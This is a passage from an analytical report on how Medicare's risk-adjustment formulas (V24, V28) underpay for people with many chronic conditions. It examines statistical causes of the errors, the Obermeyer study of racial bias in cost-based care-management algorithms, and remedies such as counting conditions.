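Among people with ten or more chronic conditions, V28 does worst for those whom it expects to be cheapest. CMS divided this group into tenths by predicted cost:

| Tenth of predicted cost, people with 10 or more chronic conditions | Mean actual cost | Mean predicted cost | Predictive ratio | Net compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $11,867 | $7,056 | 0.595 | −$4,811 |
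| Second | $14,280 | $10,563 | 0.740 | −$3,717 |
| Fifth | $21,255 | $18,859 | 0.887 | −$2,396 |
| Eighth | $32,914 | $31,652 | 0.962 | −$1,262 |
| Highest | $64,207 | $63,108 | 0.983 | −$1,099 |

The 435,000 people in the lowest tenth have at least ten chronic conditions, yet their average predicted cost is below the average cost of everyone in Medicare. Their shortfall in dollars is more than four times that of people in the highest tenth. This is a fair test because a plan could know both the number of conditions and the predicted cost before the year began.

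By contrast, V28 overpays for people who have fewer chronic conditions but high predicted costs. For those with four to six conditions in the highest tenth of predicted cost, it predicts $22,608 per person against an actual $19,862, an overpayment of $2,746.

V28's errors also vary with how many other illnesses people with the same disease have. Its overall ratio is within 0.1 percent of 1 for each of the nine disease groups below, but in every group it overpredicts costs for people with one to three chronic conditions in total and underpredicts costs for people with ten or more.

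| Disease group | V28 ratio, 1–3 chronic conditions | V28 ratio, 10 or more | V28 net compensation, 10 or more | V24 ratio, 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 1.185 | 0.886 | −$4,144 | 0.859 |
| Mental health conditions | 1.296 | 0.925 | −$2,415 | 0.947 |
| Diabetes | 1.321 | 0.925 | −$2,049 | 0.947 |
| Substance use disorder | 1.278 | 0.945 | −$1,978 | 0.960 |
| Cancer | 1.185 | 0.942 | −$1,813 | 0.967 |
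| Vascular disorders | 1.282 | 0.955 | −$1,793 | 0.956 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1.339 | 0.945 | −$1,682 | 0.964 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 1.208 | 0.950 | −$1,579 | 0.962 |
| Heart failure | 1.167 | 0.956 | −$1,505 | 0.965 |

V28 could overpay or underpay for the invented 77-year-old with diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. If she has no other chronic conditions, she belongs to groups for which V28 overpays on average, by 17 percent for heart failure and 34 percent for kidney disease. At her age, she may well also have high blood pressure, high cholesterol and an arthritic knee, all of which V24 classified as chronic but gave no weight. Enough such conditions would put her among people with heart failure and at least ten chronic conditions, for whom V28 underpays. This group includes 1.6 million people, about half of everyone with heart failure.

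The formula mostly predicts costs well for single diagnosis categories that have a weight. The main exceptions under V28 are diabetes with severe acute complications (0.850) and acute on chronic heart failure (0.863). Both share a weight with milder forms of the same disease, as described earlier, and the formula pays too much for those milder forms.

Most of the categories without a weight have ratios below 1. CMS points out that most are above 0.85 and attributes the lowest ratios to small samples, such as the few hundred women in Medicare with an ectopic pregnancy. But some large categories also have low ratios. Under V28, the ratio is 0.818 for 583,183 people with a concussion or unspecified head injury, a shortfall of $3,957 per person. It is 0.789 for 92,487 people with early or unstaged pressure sores, a shortfall of $6,221 per person. Chance cannot plausibly explain errors of that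 size in groups this large. Joynt and colleagues used pressure sores as one of the signs to identify frail elderly people, so this result suggests that the formula underpays for at least some of them.

### Whether the gap has shrunk

The December 2021 report has the cleanest comparison of the formula over time. CMS ran two versions on the same people, using their 2014 diagnoses and 2015 spending. The older version, V23, had no count terms. V24 added them, along with two categories for dementia and one for a type of pressure sore. CMS had already tested a version with count terms in its 2018 report.

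For people aged 65 and over, the results were:

| Group | Ratio, V23 | Ratio, V24 | Net compensation, V23 | Net compensation, V24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 chronic conditions | 0.972 | 0.966 | −$385 | −$459 |
| 10 or more chronic conditions | 0.930 | 0.938 | −$1,761 | −$1,575 |
| 10 or more paid conditions | 0.965 | 1.001 | −$2,014 | +$28 |

The new terms eliminated the shortfall for people with ten or more paid conditions, but removed only about a tenth of the shortfall for people with ten or more chronic conditions. The shortfall for people with seven to nine chronic conditions grew slightly. Most of the benefit went to people with many paid conditions because CMS chose to count those conditions.

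V24 more clearly improved predictions for people with dementia. V23 gave the diagnosis no weight and predicted only 89.5 percent of actual cost for the almost two million people who had it, a shortfall of $2,086 per person. V24 raised the ratio of predicted to actual cost to 1.006. Among people with ten or more chronic conditions, CMS found that this ratio improved most for those with substance use disorders, from 0.941 to 0.960, and those with mental health conditions, from 0.931 to 0.947.

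Under V28, the ratio for people aged 65 and over with ten or more chronic conditions fell to 0.909, below V23's 0.930. This does not clearly show that V28 more than reversed the earlier progress, because the versions count chronic conditions differently. V28 sorts diagnoses into 266 categories, compared with 204 in V24, and more of them count as chronic, so the same person can have a higher count under V28. The share of people with ten or more chronic conditions rose from 11 to 15 percent. Their average cost fell from 2.6 to 2.4 times the average for everyone in the test, which suggests that the group now includes people who are less ill. The data are also four years newer.

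Even so, there are reasons to suspect a real deterioration. When a group takes in people who are less seriously ill, its shortfall per person might be expected to shrink, but it grew. Multiplying each group's size by its net compensation in the first table gives an estimate that V24 moves a little under 3 percent of all spending from people with seven or more chronic conditions to people with fewer, and that V28 moves a little over 4 percent. CMS acknowledges that V24 may predict better for some disease groups because V28 dropped categories that CMS considered too sensitive to coding practices. For example, V24 gave a weight to complications of implanted devices and had a ratio of 1.000 for them. V28 gives no weight to the mechanical complications, and its ratio for the people who have them is 0.795, a shortfall of $5,936 each.

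HIV/AIDS is an exception, since the ratio for people with ten or more chronic conditions improved from 0.859 to 0.886. To settle this, CMS would have to run V24 and V28 on the same people with the same list of chronic conditions, as it did for V23 and V24. Until then, the safest reading is that the shortfall has closed for people with many paid conditions but has persisted through three versions of the formula for people with many chronic conditions.

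Noyes and colleagues (2008) and Frogner and colleagues (2011) found that Medicare's formula underpaid for people with multiple conditions or functional limitations. They studied versions of the formula that had no terms for the number of conditions a person has, so their dollar figures don't describe current payments. Their finding about multiple conditions still holds if one counts chronic conditions, but not if one counts the conditions the formula pays for.

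The finding about functional limitations has held up better. To set an extra payment for certain plans with very frail members, CMS subtracts each person's predicted cost from their actual cost and relates the difference to how many of six daily activities the person finds difficult (bathing, dressing, eating, walking, using the toilet, and getting in or out of a chair). CMS most recently did this for V28, using survey answers from 2018. The formula mostly overpredicts costs for people who have no difficulty with these activities. It underpredicts for people who have difficulty with at least one, and the shortfall grows with the number of difficulties. Only PACE organizations and some plans for people with both Medicare and Medicaid receive the extra payment, so ordinary Medicare Advantage plans must cover the shortfall themselves.

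### Nursing home residents and dialysis patients

CMS fits a separate regression for long-term residents of institutions, so their overall ratio of predicted to actual cost is 1.000 by construction. Within the group, V28 underpredicts at both ends. In the lowest tenth of predicted cost, it predicts $8,416 per person against an actual $10,212, a ratio of 0.824. In the top 1 percent, about 7,500 people, it predicts $87,824 against $95,674, a ratio of 0.918, compared with 0.967 under V24. It overpredicts by 1 to 4 percent in the fifth to ninth tenths. When CMS fitted V24, the terms for the number of conditions a person has were negative or statistically insignificant for residents, so CMS set them to zero, and residents never received the correction for having many conditions.

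Medicare's formulas can predict costs accurately for some patients with complex needs, and dialysis patients are the best example. They cost $88,529 a year on average in the 2019 data, and when they are grouped by number of chronic conditions, the largest group has ten or more. Their separate formula, introduced for 2023, has an overall ratio of predicted to actual cost of 0.997. The ratios by tenth of predicted cost range from 0.974 to 1.011, and the formula slightly overpredicts for the top 1 percent. The dialysis population is large enough for a full regression, and everyone in it shares the disease that dominates their costs.

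Errors for smaller groups within the dialysis formula have changed between versions, sometimes in direction. For patients new to Medicare, who have no diagnosis history, the 2019 version predicted 15 percent too much. CMS scaled these predictions down to match actual costs in the 2020 version. For 2023, it replaced that correction with an adjustment to the underlying data, and the new version predicts 3 percent too little. Among patients with a full year of diagnoses, the 2020 version underpaid by $2,595 for those with full Medicaid benefits and overpaid by $5,244 for those with partial benefits, because it treated the two groups alike. The 2023 version separates them, and CMS reports that its predictions are nearly perfect for patients with partial benefits and slightly too low for those with full benefits.

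### Searching for underpaid groups

All these audits examined groups chosen in advance, so they miss cases where a formula underpays for a combination of traits that nobody thought to check.

Suppose a payment formula has one weight for heart failure and one for dementia, but no additional weight for having both. It overpays by $500 for each of 900 people who have only heart failure and each of 900 who have only dementia, and underpays by $4,500 for each of 100 people who have both. The average error for everyone with heart failure is zero, as it is for everyone with dementia, because in each group 900 overpayments of $500 offset 100 underpayments of $4,500. An audit of the average error for each disease would find no problem, but a plan could expect to lose $450,000 on the 100 people with both.

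Medicare's formula contains some interaction terms, but no formula can contain them all. With 30 yes-or-no traits, there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible sets of three. Auditors who test a handful of these combinations tend to pick the ones that earlier researchers or advocates have raised.

Zink and Rose (2021), in *Identifying undercompensated groups defined by multiple attributes in risk adjustment*, used random forests to search for undercompensated groups. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits people by traits, such as whether they are over 50 or have diabetes, using the splits that best separate them by the outcome of interest. A path from the top of a tree to the bottom therefore describes a group by several traits at once. Analysts commonly use random forests to rank single traits by how much they contribute to the prediction,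 a measure called variable importance. Zink and Rose extended this measure to whole groups and called it "group importance".

They applied it to Medicare's formula, using claims from 2015 to 2018, and to the formula for the Marketplaces, where Americans without insurance from an employer or the government buy individual coverage. For the Marketplace formula, they used private insurance claims from 2016 to 2018.

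Researchers found that the Marketplace formula underpaid for several groups with multiple chronic conditions that earlier evaluations had missed. It tended to overpay for groups without chronic conditions. The underpayments were larger for groups defined by several traits, such as having both heart failure and dementia, than for groups defined by one. The researchers found no complex group for which Medicare's formula consistently underpaid or overpaid.

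The Medicare result is hard to reconcile with the shortfall that CMS reports for people with ten or more chronic conditions. One possible explanation is that thousands of different combinations of diagnoses can add up to ten, and each may be too rare to stand out in a search for specific combinations, even if the formula underpays for all of them together. The data behind the Medicare result also end before the year of spending that CMS used for V28. The two findings are compatible if Medicare's errors depend more on how many illnesses a person has than on which ones, but nobody has shown this.

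Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a formula were exactly right for all 4,495 pairs and sets of three in the example above, a conventional 5 percent significance test would still flag about 225 of them by chance. An auditor should therefore search in one set of data and confirm any finding in another, preferably from a different year. Group size matters too, since a large shortfall for 40 people could come from two or three very expensive patients.

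Some combinations of patient characteristics, such as race and number of conditions, are worth checking even without an algorithm to find them. Avalere Health's *Assessing the MA Risk-Adjustment Model's Accuracy Among Subpopulations* reports that Medicare's formula underpredicts costs for Black and Hispanic enrollees with at least five hierarchical condition categories (HCCs) and overpredicts for those with fewer. The pattern is reversed for non-Hispanic White enrollees. An audit by race alone or by number of conditions alone would average these opposite errors together.

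### Richer formulas outside the United States

The Dutch formula still underpays for chronically ill people, as van de Ven and van Kleef point out, even though it uses far more information than Medicare's, including prescriptions and spending in earlier years. This suggests that missing data is not the whole problem.

The same problem appears when researchers group people by self-reported health. *Incorporating self-reported health measures in risk equalization through constrained regression* starts from the finding that even the most sophisticated formulas underpay for people who report poor health and overpay for those who report good health.

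The Dutch result resembles CMS's finding on daily activities. In both countries, people's survey answers about their health or abilities predict costs that the formula misses. The Dutch shortfall in euros per person is a poor guide to the size of Medicare's, because the Dutch formula covers people of all ages and a different set of services.

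## Finding why the errors are larger

Costs for high-need patients may be hard to predict because the formula is too simple, few patients share the same illnesses, claims omit relevant facts, or patients have bad luck. An auditor needs to know which, since the remedies differ. For example, claims don't show whether a patient can walk, so collecting more of them won't supply that information. Bad luck such as a broken hip can't be predicted even with a better formula. Even accurate cost predictions can be unfair if cost is the wrong thing to predict.

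### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's squared error into three parts. Imagine fitting the same kind of model again and again, each time to a fresh sample of patients. For people with a given set of recorded traits, let A be their true average cost, T the average prediction from all those models, and P the prediction from any one of them. Y is a person's actual cost. Averaged over patients and samples:

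(Y − P)² = (Y − A)² + (A − T)² + (T − P)²

- Noise, (Y − A)², is the variation in cost among people whose records look the same.
- Bias, (A − T)², is the error that remains because this kind of model cannot match the true average.
- Variance, (T − P)², is the error that depends on which patients happened to be in the sample.

Suppose people with a certain record cost $20,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $30,000. A model predicts $17,000 for them on average, with a standard deviation of $1,000 across training samples. In squared dollars, noise is 900 million, squared bias is 9 million and variance is 1 million. Noise makes up 99 percent of the squared error, but the expected loss of $3,000 per person comes entirely from the bias.

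The gap in squared error between two groups is the sum of the gaps in noise, bias and variance. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that if the groups differ in noise, equalizing their errors requires either new information or a model that predicts worse than it could for some people.

The definition of noise depends on which traits count as recorded. Here, a recorded trait is anything in the payer's claims data, so a diagnosis that appears in the claims adds to bias if the formula gives it no weight. Facts missing from the claims add to noise.

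### Conditions that cost more together

The earlier example of heart failure and dementia showed that a formula that only adds separate weights can underpay for people with both diseases. The shortfall depends on how common the combination is. Suppose 8,000 people have neither a certain lung disease nor a certain kidney disease, 900 have only the lung disease, 900 have only the kidney disease, and 200 have both. Suppose also that having both costs $6,000 more than the sum of the two separate effects.

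Least squares makes the errors cancel out for each disease, so the total error is the same size in all four groups. The error per person is therefore largest in the smallest group, the people with both diseases. The formula underpays by $4,083 for each of them, overpays by $907 for each person with only one disease, and underpays by $102 for each person with neither. The rarer the combination, the larger the error per person. If 1,000 people had both diseases instead of 200, the shortfall would be only $1,793 each.

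An auditor can recognize this cause when a formula underpays for people with both diseases and overpays for people with either one alone. Adding a term for the pair of diseases should then remove the shortfall, including in data the modelers did not use to fit the formula.

Before settling on a linear formula with a few chosen interactions, CMS tried models with interactions for all diseases. According to *Mispricing in the medicare advantage risk adjustment model* (Chen, Ellis and colleagues, 2015), these models raised R-squared only slightly and mispriced some groups defined by age and sex. The small rise in R-squared is weak evidence that interactions don't matter, because a term for the pair in the example above would raise it by only about 0.0014 if individual costs varied as much as in the population Reitsma and colleagues studied. The search by Zink and Rose is better evidence, since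 it looked directly for underpaid combinations and found none that Medicare's formula consistently underpaid.

### Conditions that the formula leaves out

When the formula has no weight for a costly condition, it spreads that condition's cost over everyone, mostly through the age and sex weights. It then underpays for people who have the condition and overpays for people who do not.

Chen, Ellis and colleagues measured this by comparing the 2014 CMS-HCC model, which had 79 weighted categories, with DxCG, a commercial model that sorts diagnoses into 394 categories and weights 256 of them. They used both models to predict 2011 costs from 2010 diagnoses for 1.5 million people in traditional Medicare.

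| Diagnoses in 2010 | Share of people | Actual cost | CMS prediction | DxCG prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one condition in the CMS model | 66% | $15,715 | $15,743 | $15,677 |
| Only omitted conditions, at least one of them costly | 13% | $6,628 | $4,975 | $6,852 |
| Only omitted conditions, all low-cost | 14% | $3,997 | $4,665 | $3,955 |
| No condition in either model | 7% | $3,403 | $4,906 | $3,416 |

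The 13 percent of patients with a costly omitted condition cost almost a third more than the CMS model predicted, or $1,653 more each. R-squared was 13.8 percent for the CMS model and 16.5 percent for DxCG.

Verisk Health, which sells DxCG, funded all four authors. They counted an omitted condition as costly if it had one of the 100 largest remaining weights in DxCG, which favors that model. On the other hand, CMS had fitted its model to data from the same two years, while DxCG used data from 2005 and 2006. The models also differed in more than their number of categories, since DxCG's developers adjust its predictions to match actual spending by age, sex and level of risk.

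Omitted conditions do not explain why a formula would underpay for the very sickest patients. People in the 13 percent cost little more than half the overall average of $11,943, and the CMS model was right on average for people with at least one weighted condition. Omitted conditions better explain the underpayment for people with ten or more chronic conditions whose predicted cost is in the lowest tenth. Under V28, payments for this group cover only 59.5 percent of their costs. Their predicted costs could hardly be so low if many of their conditions carried much weight.

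The omission matters more for people new to Medicare, because CMS ignores all their diagnoses. Those with a condition that would normally count cost $14,346 on average but were predicted to cost $9,263. When Chen, Ellis and colleagues applied the ordinary formula to whatever diagnoses new members had, R-squared for that group rose from 2.0 to 17.2 percent.

When this is the cause, patients with particular codes in their claims have a shortfall that disappears once those codes are added to the regression. A better formula can therefore fix it, though CMS deliberately omits codes that doctors use at their discretion. CMS also had a political reason to omit codes when the model began in 2004. Insurers objected to supplying full records, so CMS asked them only to report which of about 70 conditions each member had. That reason no longer applies, because insurers must now submit records of their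 members' visits with all diagnoses.

### Too few patients with the same illnesses

A weight estimated from few patients depends heavily on chance. If it is based on 64 people whose costs have a standard deviation of $40,000, it will typically be off by about $5,000. Such errors would cancel out over many samples, but a payer uses one set of weights, so the same error applies to everyone with that combination of illnesses until the next update.

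Modelers often use regularization to stabilize weights by pulling them toward zero. This reduces variance but adds bias, which usually leads to underpayment for a rare, expensive illness. If the illness's true weight is $12,000 and regularization halves it, the formula underpays by about $6,000 for each patient with the illness.

A model can perform worse for a group even when its training data include many people from that group. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of acute kidney injury that performed worse for women because they made up only 6.38 percent of its 703,782 training patients. The training data still included about 45,000 women, but the model had 620,000 variables.

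To find out whether more data would help, Chen, Johansson and Sontag refit a model on samples of increasing size and plot each group's error. The error typically follows a curve of this form, where n is the number of patients from the group:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The floor, δ, is the error from bias and noise that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose the squared error for high-need patients is 500 million with 10,000 patients, 450 million with 40,000 and 425 million with 160,000. Each time the number of patients quadruples, the part of the error above 400 million halves. The floor is therefore 400 million, and more data can remove at most a fifth of the error measured with 10,000 patients.

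In their test on predicting income, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced the gap in false negatives between men and women by 40 percent. The fitted curve implied that part of the gap would persist with any amount of data. They also tried giving each group its own model, but errors rose in both groups because each model had less data.

An auditor can check for variance by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model on random resamples of the same patients, and seeing how much one person's prediction changes. Variance cannot explain V28's shortfall for people with ten or more chronic conditions, because CMS had 4.3 million of them in its data. It is a more serious concern for models built on small samples, such as Morid and Sheng's sample of about 111,000 people.

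### Severity, frailty and function

Claims are a poor guide to frailty, a reduced ability to withstand stresses such as illness or injury. A diagnosis code can show that a person has heart failure, but usually not whether they can climb stairs. According to *Validation of the JEN frailty index in the National Long-Term Care Survey*, identifying frail people has usually required questionnaires or clinical examinations. *Analysis of Functional Recovery in Older Adults Discharged to Skilled Nursing Facilities* warns that doctors often fail to code dementia and delirium, so an index based on claims may underestimate frailty in the people at highest risk.

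These missing facts predict cost. *External validation of model predicting healthcare costs* follows up a pooled analysis of four long-term studies of older people. That analysis linked both frailty and difficulty with daily activities to higher Medicare spending later. Xue, Ensrud and Lin (2020), in *Leveraging Existing Data from CMS-Linked Cohort Studies*, report that the frailty adjustment CMS uses for certain plans improves on predictions from diagnoses alone. They expect a proper frailty assessment to do better still, since neither a person's number of illnesses nor their disability is enough to identify frailty.

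In the split, an unrecorded fact counts as noise, but recording it can remove a large group error. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with heart failure, 200 cannot bathe without help and cost $30,000 on average, while the other 800 cost $15,000. If costs within each group have a standard deviation of $20,000, total noise is 436 million. The unrecorded need for help accounts for only 36 million of that, or 8 percent, but recording it would eliminate an average shortfall of $12,000 per person among the 200.

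An auditor should suspect this cause when, among people with similar claims and the same predicted cost, the errors correlate with survey answers or laboratory results, and reworking the claims data does not remove the correlation. Of the six causes, this one has the strongest evidence that it leads to underpayment for high-need patients, because of the American and Dutch survey findings described earlier.

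### Codes without order or links

Morid and Sheng follow an invented patient through several days of care. On one day, she sees two providers, has a lab test and two procedures, and then collects two drugs from a pharmacy. The payer receives three claims with the same date. The claims do not show which visit came first, whether one provider referred her to the other, or which visit led to which prescription, details that would be found only in the providers' notes.

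When a patient sees two doctors on one day, her costs may rise the next year if the first doctor found a complication and sent her to the second, but they may not if she booked two routine appointments together to save a trip. Both histories produce the same claims, so a model must predict the same cost for both. High-need patients have more of these ambiguous days because they have about three times as many providers, codes and claims as relatively healthy people.

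The missing order mainly affects models that process claims as a sequence of events. The CMS-HCC model counts a diagnosis once a year, regardless of when it occurs, so restoring the order would not change its predictions. A neural network may use the existing codes better, but it cannot recover unrecorded links.

Among people with the same predicted cost, errors grow with the number of providers who bill on the same day. This suggests that the errors may come from missing information about the order of visits and the links between them. It doesn't prove it, since people who see many providers may also be sicker in ways that claims do not show. A firmer test would be to add this information for patients whose medical records are available and see whether predictions improve.

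### Events that nobody could foresee

High-need patients have more complications, deaths and moves to costlier treatment. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of an event that costs $60,000, while healthy people have a 2 percent chance. A correct prediction includes $12,000 for this risk in the high-need group and $1,200 in the healthy group, so a formula that predicts both correctly doesn't underpay for either group on average. But the cost of the event has a standard deviation of $24,000 in the high-need group and $8,400 in the healthy group, so it adds about eight times as much unpredictable variance to the high-need group's costs.

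*Prevalence of Independence at Home–Qualifying Beneficiaries in Traditional Medicare, 2014-2021* argues that prospective models significantly underestimate costs for high-risk patients and that concurrent models suit them better. But if a formula underestimates average costs for a large group defined in advance, it is probably missing something predictable, and the error is not due to chance. A concurrent model's better fit also doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the costs, because its inputs include diagnoses from the events that incurred them.

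Deaths can also mislead an auditor who compares full-year predictions with part-year bills. Suppose a patient is predicted to cost $15,000 a year but dies after six months, having cost $10,000. The plan has received only six monthly payments, or $7,500, and has lost $2,500. Comparing the full-year prediction with the bills would show a gain of $5,000. Chen, Ellis and colleagues avoid this by counting such a patient as half an observation at $20,000 a year.

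If most patients with a disease switch to a new drug after the formula's data end, the errors in their predicted costs all go in the same direction and do not cancel out. Nobody could have predicted this when fitting the formula, but re-estimating the weights on newer data will correct it for later years.

If the errors are due to pure chance, they average out in every sizable group defined in advance, and no new variable reduces them. An auditor can never prove that no variable would reduce them, so chance should be the last explanation to accept.

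### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Part of the error | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that cost more together | Bias | A better formula |
| Conditions that the formula leaves out | Bias | A better formula |
| Too few patients with the same illnesses | Variance | More data |
| Severity, frailty and function | Noise | New variables |
| Codes without order or links | Noise | New variables, such as visit identifiers |
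| Events that nobody could foresee | Noise | Nothing |

Bootstrapping estimates variance directly, but bias and noise are hard to separate because nobody knows the true average cost of people with a rare combination of traits. Chen, Johansson and Sontag point out that when two models predict costs for the same patients, the noise is identical for both and cancels out of the comparison, so the auditor can estimate the difference in bias.

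A practical approach is to fit a flexible model to all the claims data and test it on new patients. If the gap for high-need patients closes, the formula was too simple. If the gap remains but shrinks as the sample grows, the model needs more data. If neither helps, the next step is to look for clusters of patients with unusually large errors and test new variables on a small sample of them before paying to collect those variables for everyone.

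Chen, Johansson and Sontag looked for such clusters in a model that predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from clinical notes. Error rates were similar across ethnic groups for many topics in the notes, but they ranged from 12 to 30 percent among cancer patients and from 5 to 20 percent among cardiac patients. More data or new variables would therefore be most worth collecting for cancer and cardiac patients.

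### When cost is the wrong target

All these tests use recorded cost as the ground truth. Chen, Johansson and Sontag explicitly exclude historical bias in the recorded outcome from their analysis, and the split cannot detect it. A model with no bias or variance can still be unfair if it predicts the wrong quantity.

In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care management programs. These programs give people with complex needs extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

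The researchers obtained risk scores, claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted total medical cost from the previous year's claims and excluded race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted cost almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia at the same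 score.

Both findings can be true because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than that of White patients with the same specific illnesses. They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as to distrust of the health system and to the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore ranked Black patients below equally sick White patients.

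To estimate the effect on enrollment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a program without this health gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target: total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flare up during the year. Above the 97th percentile, 14.1 percent of patients were Black under the total cost model, compared with 26.7 percent under the chronic condition model. But the chronic condition model was worse at forecasting spending, since the patients it selected accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for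 those selected by the total cost model.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, while random selection within each score level, at the same enrollment rates, would have given 18.3 percent.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This reduced bias by 84 percent according to NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, and by 86 percent according to Chicago Booth. Bias here is the number of additional chronic conditions Black patients had compared with White patients with the same score, so the 84 percent does not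 measure a change in enrollment. It also comes from a different analysis than the 47 percent.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Poor access to care can leave illness undiagnosed as well as reduce spending, so the true health gap may have been wider than the gap in counts.

### Why accurate predictions can still be unfair

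What a payer records for each person can be written as:

recorded cost = cost of needed care − needed care not received + unneeded care received

A model that predicts recorded cost perfectly still underestimates need for anyone who goes without care. If one group goes without care more often than another, the model will rank that group's members too low. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, conclude that accurate cost prediction necessarily leads to a racially biased allocation of care in this setting, and that choosing a better prediction target can sometimes prevent it.

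An auditor could mistake a wrong target for missing information about severity, because in both cases some patients are sicker than others with the same score. When the records lack information about severity, the sicker patients later cost more than predicted, whereas when the target is wrong, they cost about what the model predicted, as the Black patients in this study did.

The distinction matters because fixing one fault can worsen the other. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate their original data. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 variables, including past spending and demographics, and another from only the 128 variables that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three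 chronic diseases in the following year and selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the program.

Past spending made the predictions worse because it reflects access to care as well as illness. If two people have the same recorded health and one spent more last year, the extra spending may mean only that she sees doctors more easily. It helps predict her spending next year but is a poor guide to her need. With the other variables held fixed, a variable may rise with the recorded outcome but fall with the true one, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, leaving such a variable out improves predictions of the true outcome.

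Adding race as a predictor poses a similar risk. A regression that predicted the hospital's costs from race and the number of chronic illnesses would subtract roughly $1,801 a year from the prediction for a Black patient, so lower past spending would lead to a lower payment. Reitsma and colleagues warn that adding marginalized groups to a payment formula in this way can reinforce inequities in the data.

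Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that the problem goes beyond unequal access, because decision makers often want to know what would happen under conditions the data do not reflect. In the 1990s, researchers trained two models on the same data to predict deaths from pneumonia, and one produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma had died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively, often in intensive care. The data recorded the deaths correctly, but doctors deciding whom to admit needed to know the risk if everyone received the same care. For a payer, the comparable figure is what a patient would cost with adequate care.

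Better ways to detect a wrong target are emerging. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has auditors check whether the predicted quantity is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs or outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests AEquity, a method that compares possible targets using a small sample. On the care management data, AEquity needed 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. But it can only compare outcomes that someone has already measured.

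Choosing a target is harder for a payment formula than for a care management program. A program only has to rank patients, so it can drop cost, but a payer can't because underpayment encourages risk selection. McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2023) argue in *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* that payments for historically disadvantaged groups should exceed current spending, since accurate predictions could lock in spending that is too low. According to AJMC's *Adding social factors to risk adjustment not enough to reach health equity*, they expect plans and providers to try to attract these groups if payments are above current spending for them and below it for others.

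Massachusetts has adopted part of this reasoning in Medicaid. *Paying for Medical and Social Complexity in Massachusetts Medicaid* holds that payments should cover the cost of meeting each person's needs, rather than match past spending that may have been inequitable. *Supporting Primary Care for Medically and Socially Complex Patients* reports that when the state began paying primary care practices a fixed sum per patient in 2023, the payment model's developers checked its results by race to make sure it did not underpay for minority patients.

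## Adding missing clinical information to the formula

When a formula underpays for sick people because it lacks a fact about them, the most direct remedy is to keep the regression and add that fact as a variable. Least squares then makes the errors sum to zero across the people the variable describes. Since 2017, Medicare has added diagnoses, counts of conditions and separate regressions for different populations. For a few plans, it also uses survey answers about daily activities.

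Congress ordered much of this in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The law required Medicare to pay private plans more for members with more diseases. It also required separate adjustments for people with full and partial Medicaid benefits, and a study of extra diagnosis codes for mental illness, substance use and kidney disease. Medicare split the formula by Medicaid status in 2017, added the extra diagnoses in 2019, and began phasing in adjustments for the number of diseases in 2020.

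### Counting conditions

Medicare's formula already increased payment for each additional condition by adding up the conditions' weights. CMS interpreted the law as requiring a further payment based on the number of conditions. CMS's *Advance Notice of Methodological Changes for Calendar Year (CY) 2020* (2018) describes the term for five conditions as the expected extra cost of having any five. The term is a rough substitute for listing every combination of diseases.

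CMS put forward three designs for 2019: one counted only paid conditions (those with a payment weight), one counted all conditions, and one had no count. It chose to count only paid conditions. The only reason given in the 2018 notice is that the all-condition version got little support from commenters. CMS's general design rules suggest a stronger reason, since counting all conditions would pay plans for the vague and discretionary diagnoses that CMS deliberately leaves out. The drawback of counting only paid conditions, as the audits showed, is that the count terms improved cost predictions far less for people with many chronic conditions than for people with many paid ones.

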